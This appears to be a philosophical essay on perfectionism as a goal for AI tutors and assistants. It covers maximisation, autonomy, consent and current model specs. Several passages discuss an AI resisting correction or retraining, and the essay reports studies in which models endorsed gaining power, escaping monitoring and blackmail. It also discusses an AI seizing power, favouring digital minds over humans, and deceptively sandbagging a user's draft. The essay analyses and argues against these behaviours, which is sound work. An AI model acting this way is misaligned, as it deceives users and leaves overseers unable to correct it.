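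People need this permission because they have their own lives to lead, but an AI tutor can work all night. So the permission should belong to Ana, and the AI should have to respect it. Merely allowing the AI to stop wouldn't make it stop, because even an AI with the limited aim of bringing Ana to level 50 might keep going to raise the probability that she gets there from 99% to 99.9%.

Duties of respect would protect Ben. Perfectionists can argue that these duties come from the goods themselves, because friendship and community are impossible without respect. But this argument covers only some goods. An AI could find an excellent proof or teaching method while treating Ben badly. Its designers would also have to decide whether it may break a duty once to prevent five similar breaches by other people. Permitting this would make the AI a maximiser again, this time of respect, while forbidding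 it would mean that the AI sometimes allows something worse to happen.

Rawls's moderate perfectionism treats excellence as one value among several. Perfectionists can then base Ben's protection and Ana's permission on principles other than excellence. The clause already works like this, because its rule about fair shares comes from justice. But somebody has to decide how much excellence matters compared with everything else. If it matters very little, an AI could follow the clause faithfully and never do anything that a perfectionist would notice. Laukkonen and colleagues also favour a mixture, but they mix accounts of flourishing, and an AI could still try to maximise the whole mixture.

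Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute that rational agents, human or artificial, have to maximise expected utility. If they are right, developers can choose between these forms without making an AI irrational. But many training methods reward an AI for getting the highest score it can, so developers could easily end up with the maximising form without meaning to.

### Maximising on a large scale

A very capable AI trying to maximise excellence could do far more than one person with the same goal. Some of the things it could do are alarming, but the goal would justify each of them only in combination with a further premise.

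| What a maximising AI might do | What else it would have to assume |
|---|---|
| Prove theorems instead of teaching Ana | Results count apart from people's lives, or the AI's own achievements count |
| Redesign human beings | Excellence counts equally whether or not it develops the nature people have now |
| Favour digital minds over people | Digital minds matter morally, and either they already exist or creating them is as good as helping people who do |
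| Pursue its own excellence | The AI is one of the beings whose excellence counts |
| Resist correction | The correction would reduce excellence, and the AI can trust its own judgement about this |

The words "each person" in the clause exclude some of these assumptions. A shorter target, such as "maximise excellence", would leave them all open.

### Theorems and the people who prove them

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The problem, which Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only as a polynomial in n, the length of the grid's side. The conjecture, which dates from the late 1970s, was that the number needed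 for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant c, which outgrows every polynomial. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

The value of a result depends on what people already knew, and OpenAI's theorem added little because it was slightly weaker and came second. But if two mathematicians had found these proofs independently, the second would have achieved almost as much as the first, because the value of an achievement depends mostly on what somebody did to reach it.

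An internal research version of Claude, rather than a person, found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the proof into code that a computer could check, as 张 reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). People do contribute indirectly to such results. After OpenAI released a large set of solutions to open problems in October, the mathematician Roman Sauer noted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that two of them, on very different problems, used a construction from Sauer's own work.

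A non-humanistic perfectionist can value the proof of VP ≠ VNP as much as if Ana had found it. A perfectionist who counts only human lives will value it for what people can do with it, including understanding it. On the day of the two proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, and that they had then checked, simplified and clarified the argument. Their work on the argument is also an achievement, though a different one from solving the problem.

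OpenAI released 372 results in October, and the next day hardly any human understood any of them. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the solutions to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards this proof for as long as he had known her. She could feel vindicated, because she had never doubted the conjecture, but she could not read the paper without an AI's help.

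Whether a maximising AI would prefer results to people depends on what it counts as excellence. Suppose it could either prove a theorem tonight or spend five years helping Ana find the proof. If results count in themselves, it should prove the theorem tonight and start on the next one. If only human achievement counts, it should keep the proof to itself, even if other people need it.

Aaronson considers a similar demand, that nobody should use AI to solve mathematicians' open problems, and calls it untenable. He thinks a ban would protect mathematicians' careers without serving the public, that anyone is free to try the problems, and that nobody could enforce a ban. These are good reasons to let AI publish proofs. Human achievement can still be valuable, but these reasons show that other things can matter more, and an AI that maximised human achievement alone couldn't take those things into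 account.

An AI that valued both results and achievements would also have to consider future mathematicians. In the *Proofs and Prompts* collection, Henry Wilton calls open problems a resource that the mathematical community has built up over decades or even centuries, and that gives the community structure and long-term goals. Henry Bradford worries that bright young people may no longer have enough reason to spend years learning the craft. These are first reactions, written within days of the release, so they aren't evidence that fewer people will learn mathematics. If Bradford's worry is right, though, a steady supply of AI results could leave fewer people able to appreciate them.

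### Improving people or replacing them

Human-nature perfectionism gives people some protection against replacement. An AI that promoted the development of human nature might have reason to help people think faster or live longer, since this would develop capacities they already have. It might even prefer a future generation of cleverer humans to the present one. But it would have no reason to replace humans with beings of another kind, because those beings would have no human nature to develop. Changing "human nature" to "valuable capacities" allowed the clause to include Ruth, but it removed this protection, because a machine could have valuable capacities too.

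Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider machines that are conscious and have interests in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they think most popular theories of well-being allow for such beings. Theories that list objective goods clearly do. A digital mind could have intellectual virtues beyond the human range, and it could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect motivation to do what is right. It might maintain more and deeper friendships than a person can. Hurka and John Tasioulas developed an account of achievement in which the best achievements meet challenging goals through plans that divide into increasingly intricate sub-plans. A machine could pursue such plans without losing concentration or motivation.

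Digital minds might also need much less energy than people. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

A perfectionist AI need not create digital minds, even if they could achieve more excellence than humans. Jan Narveson held that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", and a perfectionist could likewise want to develop existing people without wanting to create more excellent ones. Taken strictly, this view implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, so most people would accept only a weaker version. It also doesn't protect humans once digital minds exist. Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian would then have to transfer all resources to the digital minds and let humanity perish, unless people were still useful.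 A perfectionist who maximised a simple sum of excellence would have to do the same if digital minds produced more excellence from those resources.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper seems to confuse one mind that outweighs a person with many minds that do so collectively. The difference matters to perfectionists because a billion minds of ordinary ability would count for a great deal in a simple sum, but for nothing under a rule that considers only the best life.

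Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Judged by total well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth. Even if greater excellence counted for more, so that value rose with the square of resources, the digital minds' share would still yield about 99.98% of the maximum. But an AI that simply maximised value would reject a compromise that lost even 0.02% of the possible value. It would need some other reason to accept, such as doubt about its own values or the expectation that people would resist.

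### The AI's own excellence and human correction

An AI can have a reason to resist correction even if it doesn't care about itself. Suppose Ana's tutor makes students work things out, and the company plans to retrain it to give answers faster. If the tutor aims to maximise students' development and predicts that they will learn less after the change, it has a reason to prevent it. It would still accept corrections that it expected to help, but people would lose control when it was confident and wrong.

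An AI that also valued its own excellence would have a further reason to resist. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, tested this by training language models on answers revised to fit each of three "constitutions", or written sets of principles. Another model, or in some cases the same one, revised the answers. Under the "Virtuous" constitution, the model should pursue excellence in ways suited to its own capacities, with autonomy, dignity, honesty and justice. Under the "Subordinate" constitution, based on Aristotle's account of natural slaves, it should serve ends that humans set. Under the "Generic" constitution, it should be helpful and harmless.

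The researchers then asked the models whether they endorsed 779 statements on topics such as gaining power or escaping monitoring. They also gave larger models 240 scenarios in which staff emails revealed a plan, such as replacing the model or making it seek approval before acting. Virtuous models endorsed more of the risky positions than the other two kinds, and they acted against the staff's plans more often than Subordinate models did. But Subordinate models were more willing to help with weapons, crime and misinformation, while Virtuous models were about as safe as Generic ones in this respect.

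Some of this difference comes from the definitions. The Virtuous constitution explicitly called for autonomy, and the scenarios counted asking for reconsideration as resistance, along with blackmail. Most people would want Ana's tutor to object to a bad plan as long as it then let the company decide. Neither constitution covers the useful combination of an AI that refuses to help build a weapon but still lets people switch it off. Del Pinal and colleagues accept that a virtuous superintelligence might allow humans to flourish, but point out that this "would not be entirely up to us".

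The clause concerns the excellence of users, so it doesn't tell an AI to pursue its own, but what an AI learns in training may extend beyond users. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on helpful answers and 500 answers about a single kind of harm, either harassment or illegal acts. The models still picked up the wider ethical outlook of the constitution behind those answers. An AI trained to prize excellence in Ana might similarly come to prize its own, though neither paper tested this.

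### Flourishing as a formula

A maximising AI needs something to maximise. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose a formula:

F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

The letters after the weights stand for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. The weights add up to 1 and represent society's priorities. Flourishing then enters the AI's objective:

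R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is profit, engagement, efficiency or output. Ruan and colleagues expect β to approach 1 as advanced AI makes goods abundant, so that flourishing becomes the dominant aim. But flourishing would become dominant only if α also fell, which they don't say. The units matter too, because if a company measured profit in dollars and flourishing on a ten-point scale, and both weights were 1, an extra $1,000 of profit would outweigh any possible gain in flourishing.

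The sum also lets one kind of well-being compensate for another. With equal weights, a companion chatbot that raised emotional well-being by 12 points and lowered relational well-being by 6 would raise F by 1. With weights of 0.1 on emotional and 0.3 on relational well-being, F would fall by 0.6. The result depends on the weights, which nobody has yet calibrated. In another version of the formula, F adds up the flourishing of everyone in a population. Unless the weights shrink as the population grows, an AI could raise that total by adding people whose lives are barely worth living, as in Parfit's world Z.

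Ruan and colleagues don't think the framework is ready to be used as an AI's reward. They would approve an AI project only if it does more good than would have happened without it, keeps every dimension above an agreed threshold, imposes no unacceptable loss on any affected group, still passes when the weights and assumptions are varied, and does at least as well as the feasible alternatives. In their hypothetical example, a firm introduces AI that raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy, security and meaning in their work. The firm has to redesign the project, however large the gain in output. These safeguards avoid the formula's worst results by constraining the maximisation.

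Even with the safeguards, this isn't a perfectionist target, because the six dimensions don't include knowledge or achievement. Ana could score well on all six without ever opening another mathematics book. Ruan and colleagues do, however, allow for more dimensions.

### Promoting mathematics mathematically

In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, Peli Grietzer argues that flourishing is the wrong kind of thing to maximise, because it is partly a way of deciding what to do. A mathematician tries to do excellent mathematics partly because it will lead to more excellent mathematics. If we treated her work only as a means to future mathematics, we would never find the good of mathematics, since the future work would also be a means to something later. But she does want the subject to advance, so her work isn't just a ritual either. Grietzer describes this way of acting as "promote x x-ingly".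 The mathematician promotes mathematics mathematically, as a kind person promotes kindness kindly. He calls this "eudaimonic rationality", after the Greek word for flourishing.

The account draws on the mathematician Terence Tao, who thinks the best mathematics belongs to a larger story that goes on to generate more good mathematics of many kinds. Grietzer infers that for a practice to work this way, its best actions must also be roughly the ones that do most for its future.

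Staying within the practice limits the damage one person's mistakes can do. Scientists who promote science scientifically submit their work to other scientists, who can reject it. If they cared only about spreading the truth, they would have reason to use fraud, threats and bribery whenever these worked. Grietzer also thinks that totals of excellence lose their meaning outside a practice. If Aristotle's philosophy is among the greatest ever written, a maximiser has to decide whether to fill the universe with separate civilisations that each produce it again, a question that someone simply trying to do good philosophy never has to answer.

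For virtues such as honesty, which apply to everything an AI does, Grietzer proposes a rule with two parts. Each action gets one score for how honest it is and another for how much honesty the AI can expect of itself afterwards. Both scores have upper limits, and the second limit is lower. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3, and Ana's proof has a gap:

| | Honesty now | Future honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
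| Tell her everything bluntly | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Explain the gap and leave a minor flaw for tomorrow | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Lie to gain a position of great influence for honesty | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The AI gives up a little honesty now so that Ana will be more willing to listen. It won't tell the lie, no matter how much honesty that might lead to later. An AI that maximised total honesty without these limits would tell the lie if the expected gain in honesty was large enough.

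Grietzer applies the same idea to *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to accept correction. An AI that tried to maximise its corrigible behaviour over its lifetime might seize power to stop anyone from making it less corrigible, but an AI that promoted corrigibility while remaining open to correction itself would not. For the tutor that resists retraining, this approach is much better than asking it to calculate whether obedience will produce more excellence.

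A practice may not have firm boundaries. In an essay in The Gradient, Grietzer asks whether an AI mathematician is still doing mathematics when it opens a programming tool, searches for papers, or "harvests Earth for compute". A human mathematician picks up a pen and takes the bus to work, so some supporting activities must be allowed. Grietzer suggests that these activities have their own standards, but admits that an AI marriage therapist on Mars might harvest Earth to serve its clients better. Grietzer relies on kindness, honesty and respect for others to rule this out. Most of the safety therefore comes from these general virtues, and little from promoting mathematics mathematically.

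The virtues are vague. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *aligning to virtues* asks whom a kind AI would be kind to, and to whom or what a dutiful AI would owe its duty. The commenter would not expect many humans in a future created by an AI that owed kindness to all sentient beings. Digital minds would then threaten people even without a maximiser.

A reader commenting on Grietzer's essay asks why this kind of reasoning should be natural for machines. If a machine's nature is to optimise, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is uninformative. If machines have some other excellence of their own, Grietzer needs to explain what it is and why it would match human virtue. The reader still thinks human virtues may be the best substitute available. That seems right, and a developer could adopt them for that reason without believing they come naturally to AI.

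OpenAI's release of 372 results in October is an awkward case for the theory. It promoted mathematics by producing mathematics, but Wilton thought it could do great harm to the mathematical community. Grietzer could reply that papers nobody can read are not excellent in Tao's sense, because they do too little to continue the story of mathematics. But AI systems may be able to continue that story without human readers. The formula protects the practice of mathematics, but it protects Ana's place in that practice only if human understanding is part of what makes mathematics excellent.

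Grietzer also concedes that the best action within a practice isn't always best for its future. A billionaire might promise $100 billion to mathematical research if a leading mathematician did some long division by hand. The theory depends on such cases being rare and on ordinary good work being competitive with seeking power. An aspiring actor could become president of the United States first and then choose among directors, but starting in a regional theatre usually works well enough. For an AI that could gain power easily, the slower route might not be competitive. *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, an earlier statement of the idea, hypothesises that such values are a workable target for AI.

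These objections weaken the claim that eudaimonic rationality is natural for AI, but the two-part rule remains useful as a design. Grietzer accepts that one can describe an AI that follows the rule as maximising an unusual function. But this function gives most of its weight to how the AI acts now, so the AI can't justify mistreating Ben by pointing to a thousand future students.

The clause could take the mixed form and borrow this priority:

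> Help each person develop and use their valuable capacities, and enjoy goods such as knowledge, friendship and freedom from pain, to a high degree. When neither of two worthwhile options is better, explain how they differ and leave the choice to the person. When help is scarce, give everyone a fair share, with priority to people below a decent level, even if others could achieve more. Never wrong anyone to achieve these aims, let people stop when they have had enough, and accept correction even if you expect it to reduce excellence.

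Ana can now go home at six, and Ben is safe from the confusing lessons. Some theorems may go unproved as a result, or an AI may prove them first. Accepting correction has a more serious drawback. If the company retrains the tutor to keep students dependent on it, the tutor may object but has to let this happen. The clause also still lacks a rule about whose corrections count. If an AI accepted them from anyone, how good it was would depend on whoever changed it last.

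## Limiting what the AI may do to improve someone

The clause lets people stop when they have had enough, but it doesn't limit how an AI may get them to start. Kant thought that nobody could have a duty to perfect another person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is because many of the goods perfectionists value depend on self-direction. Ben's tutor can explain fractions, but Ben has to understand them himself, and nobody can force him into a friendship.

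Perfectionists reply that we can still give people the conditions they need to develop. A town can open a library, and an AI can patiently explain the same step as many times as needed. According to the encyclopedia, Kant's point may also explain why each person should, in practice, care more about her own perfection than about other people's, since she can do more about it. This doesn't apply to Ben's tutor, because the clause gives it no perfection of its own to pursue, so it can only work indirectly, by providing the conditions for others to develop.

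Kant's claim is about what is possible, so it limits an AI less than it seems to. Nobody can learn fractions for Ben, but an AI could withhold answers until he has learned them, or frighten him about his job prospects. These methods change his conditions too, and some would probably work. Kant's claim doesn't settle whether an AI may use them.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related worry in *Living By Your Own Strength*, a LessWrong post from December 2008. Our ancestors strung their own bows and wove their own baskets, while we depend on tools we don't understand and couldn't make. In a follow-up, *Free to Optimize*, he defines optimisation as the ability to squeeze the future into regions that rank high in one's preferences. Living by your own strength means doing some of this squeezing yourself. If a superintelligent AI found Ben a better job and better friends than he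 could have found alone, he would have more of what he wants but would have done much less to get it himself.

Yudkowsky models a better arrangement on the law. Courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict what will happen and plan accordingly. An AI could similarly improve the background conditions of people's lives, with cures and cheap tutoring, and leave the planning to them. He starts from preferences but reaches nearly the same answer as the perfectionists who reply to Kant. The idea is harder to apply in detail. For example, Ben already uses a spell-checker, and nobody thinks that makes his letters less his own.

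### Whether the person has to agree

Many critics of perfectionist politics accept an *endorsement constraint*, the view that an activity improves someone's life only if she accepts its value. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka defended it in 1990. Religious worship is the usual example. A man who goes to church only because his employer checks attendance, and thinks the service is nonsense, doesn't seem to get whatever good worship offers.

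Under the strong version of the constraint, a person benefits from an activity only if she affirms its value. The weak version requires only that she not be alienated from it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a government that offers tax breaks to people who visit art museums. Visitors with no opinion about art gain nothing under the strong version but may gain something under the weak one.

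Suppose an AI talks Tom, the contented parcel sorter, into an evening class in local history by mentioning the good pub next door. If Tom has no views about history, the class may still do him good under the weak version. If he thinks history is a waste of time and spends the hour wishing he were watching football, the class does him no good under either version.

The philosopher Steven Wall objects that the constraint generalises too quickly from cases like worship. This seems right about abilities, since a boy who hated every swimming lesson can still swim when he falls off a boat. Kymlicka could answer that swimming was merely useful to the boy, but it is harder to say this about a girl who hated learning to read and now loves novels. She accepts the value of reading today, so defenders of the constraint have to decide whether people must accept an activity's value at the time or can do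 so later. If later acceptance is enough, an AI could push people as hard as it liked, provided it could also get them to accept the value of the activity afterwards.

Hurka replied in 1995 that the constraint counts much more against making people do good things than against taking bad options away. A state that bans prostitution doesn't force anyone into an activity she thinks worthless, and she can still choose for herself among worthwhile activities. An AI that blocked Ana's phone game would likewise leave her free to do mathematics, see her friends or go to bed.

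The reply works only if the activity is worthless, and the phone game probably isn't, since even trivial pleasures have some value. An AI that managed Ana's phone could also remove one distraction after another until mathematics was the most interesting thing left. It would never have compelled her to do anything, but the result would be much the same as if it had.

Ronald Dworkin tried to extend the constraint to cover removals. He thought a good life is a skilled response to the challenge that one's circumstances present, and that nobody can improve this challenge by having it "narrowed, simplified, and bowdlerized" in advance. Richard Arneson and others have criticised this picture of a good life. The picture also has an odd result for AI, because an assistant that does everything for Ana simplifies her challenge at least as much as one that hides her game. Dworkin could reply that she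 asked for the first simplification and not the second, but then the difference depends on her request rather than on how skilfully she responds to her challenge.

### Autonomy as part of the good

Tom may have a complaint about being steered into the history class even if it would benefit him. Mill and Raz both explain this complaint within perfectionism, by making autonomy part of a good life. Mill calls it individuality, and describes it as a person developing his faculties according to "his own mode of laying out his existence". Its value helps justify his harm principle, that governments may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. If someone else designs Tom's life, even well, it lacks one of the goods that perfectionists want him to have.

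But if autonomy is only one good among several, other goods can outweigh it. The encyclopedia's example is a law against dangerous recreational drugs that would stop many people from ruining their lives while infringing the individuality of only a few. Mill needs to show why individuality should take priority here, and calling it an ingredient of a good life doesn't show that.

An AI that weighed autonomy in this way would have to estimate how much a loss of autonomy matters. If it put the benefit of the history class at 10 and the loss of autonomy at 4, it would steer Tom into the class. It would then make similar estimates for millions of other people and repeat its mistakes each time. An AI that underrated an evening of football with old friends would conclude that the benefit of steering people outweighed the loss of autonomy for almost everyone.

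Raz would permit more interference than Mill in one respect. He thinks autonomy requires an adequate range of worthwhile options, and that adding bad ones contributes nothing of value. Removing a bad option therefore needn't deprive a person of any autonomy worth having. Raz keeps a harm principle, but his version also covers harm people do to themselves, so it would permit some coercion for a person's own good. If the phone game were worthless, he would see little loss in taking it from Ana, who has plenty of better options.

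Joel Feinberg instead treated autonomy as a sovereign right that others may not infringe even when it would be best for the person. This suits an AI better than weighing autonomy against other goods, because the protection doesn't disappear whenever the AI becomes confident that it knows best. The drawback is that the AI must sometimes let someone make a serious mistake. The right also gives an AI limited guidance, because it forbids people to interfere with Tom but doesn't oblige anyone to help him, and an AI influences people mostly through the help it gives or declines to give.

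### Influence that nobody can avoid

Hurka thinks that coercion is usually a clumsy way to promote the good. Chatbots can rarely coerce anyone, but they can praise one plan more warmly than another, mention it first, or make it easier to carry out. Jeremy Waldron objects when governments use such gentler methods. He thinks that deliberately changing someone's payoffs can be manipulative, and that it can be insulting because it treats the person as unable to decide on the merits. If a tax break gets Tom into a museum, he has gone for the money rather than the paintings.

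George Sher replies that no government can avoid shaping what people want, since taxes, roads and schools all do so even when nobody intends it. He concludes that a government doesn't reduce autonomy any further by producing such effects on purpose. The encyclopedia adds that a well-designed measure might cancel pressures that stop people from seeing their reasons clearly. For example, an AI that silenced the game's notifications might leave Ana better able to decide whether she wanted to play.

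Part of this applies to a personal AI. It has to choose how long its answers are, what tone they take, and whether to offer to explain, and whatever it chooses will affect what people learn.

But a tax break is public and the same for everyone. Newspapers can attack it and the next government can repeal it. An assistant can use months of conversation to choose a different influence for each user, try another if the first fails, and do all this in private. It is also misleading to treat all influence alike because some is unavoidable. A doctor's tone of voice always affects her patients, but this doesn't entitle her to use whichever tone will get them to agree to surgery. Sher's reply doesn't remove the insult either, since Tom can reasonably mind being handled even if he would have been influenced anyway.

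An AI that argues for excellence needs a limit on persistence as well as a ban on secrecy. Perfectionists would like to allow any amount of argument that is open and honest, but chatbots can shift people's political views, and one that argued openly for the history class might well persuade Tom whether or not the class was right for him. The AI could give its reasons once, answer his questions, and then drop the subject.

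### A finished essay

Suppose Ben's local newspaper invites readers to send in 800 words on returning to education as an adult, and allows them to use AI. Ben would like to see his name in print. He could write something decent in about six hours, and he would probably learn a good deal from doing it. Instead he gives an assistant some notes and asks for a finished essay. It could respond in five ways:

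- write the essay;
- write it and offer to show him how it is put together;
- ask for his three main points before it writes anything;
- refuse, and offer him a lesson;
- write a deliberately dull draft, tell him it is the best it can do, and count on him to rewrite it.

The theories differ on these. The first column of verdicts in the table is for a perfectionist who cares only about Ben's capacities.

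| | Only capacities count | Endorsement constraint | Autonomy as one good | Autonomy as a right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write it | Only if he uses the time better | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write it and offer a lesson | Only if he is likely to accept, or uses the time better | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ask for his main points | Allowed | No benefit if he thinks it pointless | Allowed if the burden is small | Allowed if he can skip it |
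| Refuse | Required if he would then write it himself | No benefit if he thinks writing pointless | Allowed for a large gain | Allowed, since he can go elsewhere |
| Secretly spoil the draft | Required if it works best | Allowed if he comes to value the rewriting | Allowed for a large enough gain | Forbidden |

Someone who cares only about capacities can't judge even the first response without knowing what Ben will do with the six hours. The assistant may have helped him develop by writing the essay if he spends the time on fractions, but not if he spends it asleep. To find out, the assistant would have to question him about his evening, which most adults would resent. The judgement also assumes that Ben learns more from writing an essay than from studying a good one, and only experiments can settle that.

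When the AI offers Ben a lesson, he has to read one sentence. That is hard to object to the first time, but by the twentieth essay the offers will be nagging.

Asking Ben for his main points is a form of friction, a small obstacle that makes people slow down or do part of the work. The question serves the aim he came with, even if it also makes him think, because his own points will make the essay sound more like him. But a ten-minute delay that served only to wear him down would make one of his options harder in order to move him to another, which is what Waldron objects to.

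Refusing is honest, and Feinberg's right permits it because nobody owes Ben an essay. But it would probably fail to improve him. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance and make people engage less. Ben would most likely find the refusal annoying, learn nothing from it, and get his essay from another company's assistant. If every large company's assistant refused, the refusals would work like a ban, because he would have nowhere else to go.

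Three of the four views allow the dull draft under some conditions. Ben might exercise his capacities by rewriting the whole thing, produce the best work of his life and endorse the result. The trick is still wrong, because Ben judged the draft believing it was an honest attempt, and the assistant used his trust to influence him. Sher's reply doesn't excuse this, since the assistant could have given him a good draft instead. Someone who treats autonomy as one good among several can condemn the trick only by finding that the loss of autonomy outweighed what Ben gained. That seems the wrong kind of reason, which suggests that a perfectionist AI needs a rule against deception that doesn't depend on its estimate of anybody's good.

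The best of the five responses is probably for the AI to ask a question or two that would improve the essay and then write it, and to offer the lesson once.

### Help that Ben has authorised

The answer changes if Ben told the assistant in September that he wanted to become a better writer and that it should make him do his own first drafts. When he asks for an essay in November, the assistant can insist that he write the first draft without being paternalistic, because he agreed to this and the goal is his own.

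Laukkonen and colleagues also make consent the test of what an AI may do to improve someone. They think some people may want a system that just follows instructions, and that others should be able to choose one that supports their long-term development. In their view, an AI meant to encourage flourishing easily becomes paternalistic when its values are hidden, it pushes users towards a narrow set of values, and it excuses this as kindness.

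Anderson and colleagues propose a practical version of this, in which every provider of language models offers at least one widely available, opt-in mode that is trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would also choose the assistant's role. A *concierge* carries out the task, a *collaborator* thinks it through with them, and a *coach* challenges them. For example, a concierge would write Ben's essay, while a coach would ask to see his draft. When the assistant pushes back, it must give a short reason based on the user's stated goals or on the evidence, and the user can overrule it or switch roles.

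They would still use ordinary training on people's preferences for tasks such as summarising and coding. They object to using it for advice on how to live, where problems often build up over many conversations. A woman might keep asking an AI whether a possible partner's vague messages are a good sign. Telling her once that he is probably just busy does no harm, but hearing it every few days for two months may keep her from accepting that he isn't interested. A training method that scores answers one at a time will never detect this problem.

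The proposal answers much of the objection about paternalism, but Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults, labels and menu design also steer people. A bigger difficulty is that the proposal may not reach the people it is meant for. The most alarming examples Anderson and colleagues give involve users whose delusions a chatbot encouraged for days or weeks. Someone who believes he is close to a great discovery is unlikely to switch on a mode that will challenge him. The assistant could suggest the mode when it notices signs of trouble, but it would then have to monitor users for those signs without their consent.

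They would track outcomes such as less regret, clearer thinking and progress towards the user's goals, so their target isn't perfectionist either. Ben may never regret letting a concierge write for him, and if he doesn't want to write well, there is little reason for the well-being mode to teach him.

Authorised help also raises a problem when people change their minds. Suppose the newspaper's deadline is midnight, and Ben, who asked in September for a coach, now just wants the essay written. Anderson and colleagues would let him overrule his earlier instruction. This seems right for an essay, perhaps after one reminder of what he said. But in September he might have asked for something stricter, such as an assistant that would refuse him finished essays until the end of term even if he begged, and that request would have been his own too. A waiting period would be a reasonable compromise,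 because it would hold him to his plan for an hour and then let him change it. If he could never change it, the assistant might be enforcing goals he no longer had.

An AI might also try to work out what people would authorise if they thought about it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) calls for AI systems that can distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. Records of choices can't show the difference, since a woman who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or afraid of her parents. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct preferences for bias or missing information, but the paper argues that someone then has to judge what counts as full information or a distorted choice. So when an AI concludes that Ben would want to write his own essay,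 that conclusion probably rests partly on a view about what is worth wanting. It is safer to rely on goals that Ben has stated himself and can look up and delete.

Many people have never thought about what they want from an assistant, and don't know how much they use one. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied people who treat language models as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, this use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. Another 52 people donated 140,000 of their prompts. They were often unaware that they used AI in this way, and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis. Fifty-two people who volunteer their chat histories aren't a typical sample, but the method is promising because it gives people facts about their own behaviour and lets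 them decide whether to change it.

Their approval in the moment is a poor substitute for this. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might undermine users' own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but the risk appeared to be growing. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly than others. An assistant that treated high ratings as permission would learn to do more of what weakened people's judgement.

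### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is facilitating human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to a perfectionist aim, though it concerns only the capacities people use to run their own lives. However, the foundation of the whole document is faithfulness to what people intend, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should exercise good judgement while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

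Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that bears most directly on Ben. In it, OpenAI says it is a mistake to follow instructions literally or chase immediate approval, and also a mistake to decide privately what someone "really" wants, which risks "paternalism or worse". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant facts or a chance to think. For example, the user might regret sending an angry email, or see that a harder choice fits their deeper commitments. The model can point this out, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

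So the assistant may remind Ben that he wanted to learn to write, but it must write the essay if he still wants it to. Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people about their mistakes, then letting them make them. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases. The revision also gives less prominence to loving humanity and being curious, which used to have their own sections. OpenAI called this retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz thinks it is a mistake to treat loving humanity as a matter of style.

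OpenAI had already ruled out the draft clause in its original form. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and not one that models should pursue autonomously. It reasons that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of the good would make OpenAI the judge of morality for everyone. But in November the company's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment". These statements are consistent if empowerment means giving people more control over what happens to them, but they would conflict if it meant making people more capable whether or not they wanted to be.

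Anthropic's January 2026 constitution gives its Claude models slightly more room for initiative. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude should simply supply it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them. Anthropic also regards paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. It warns that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

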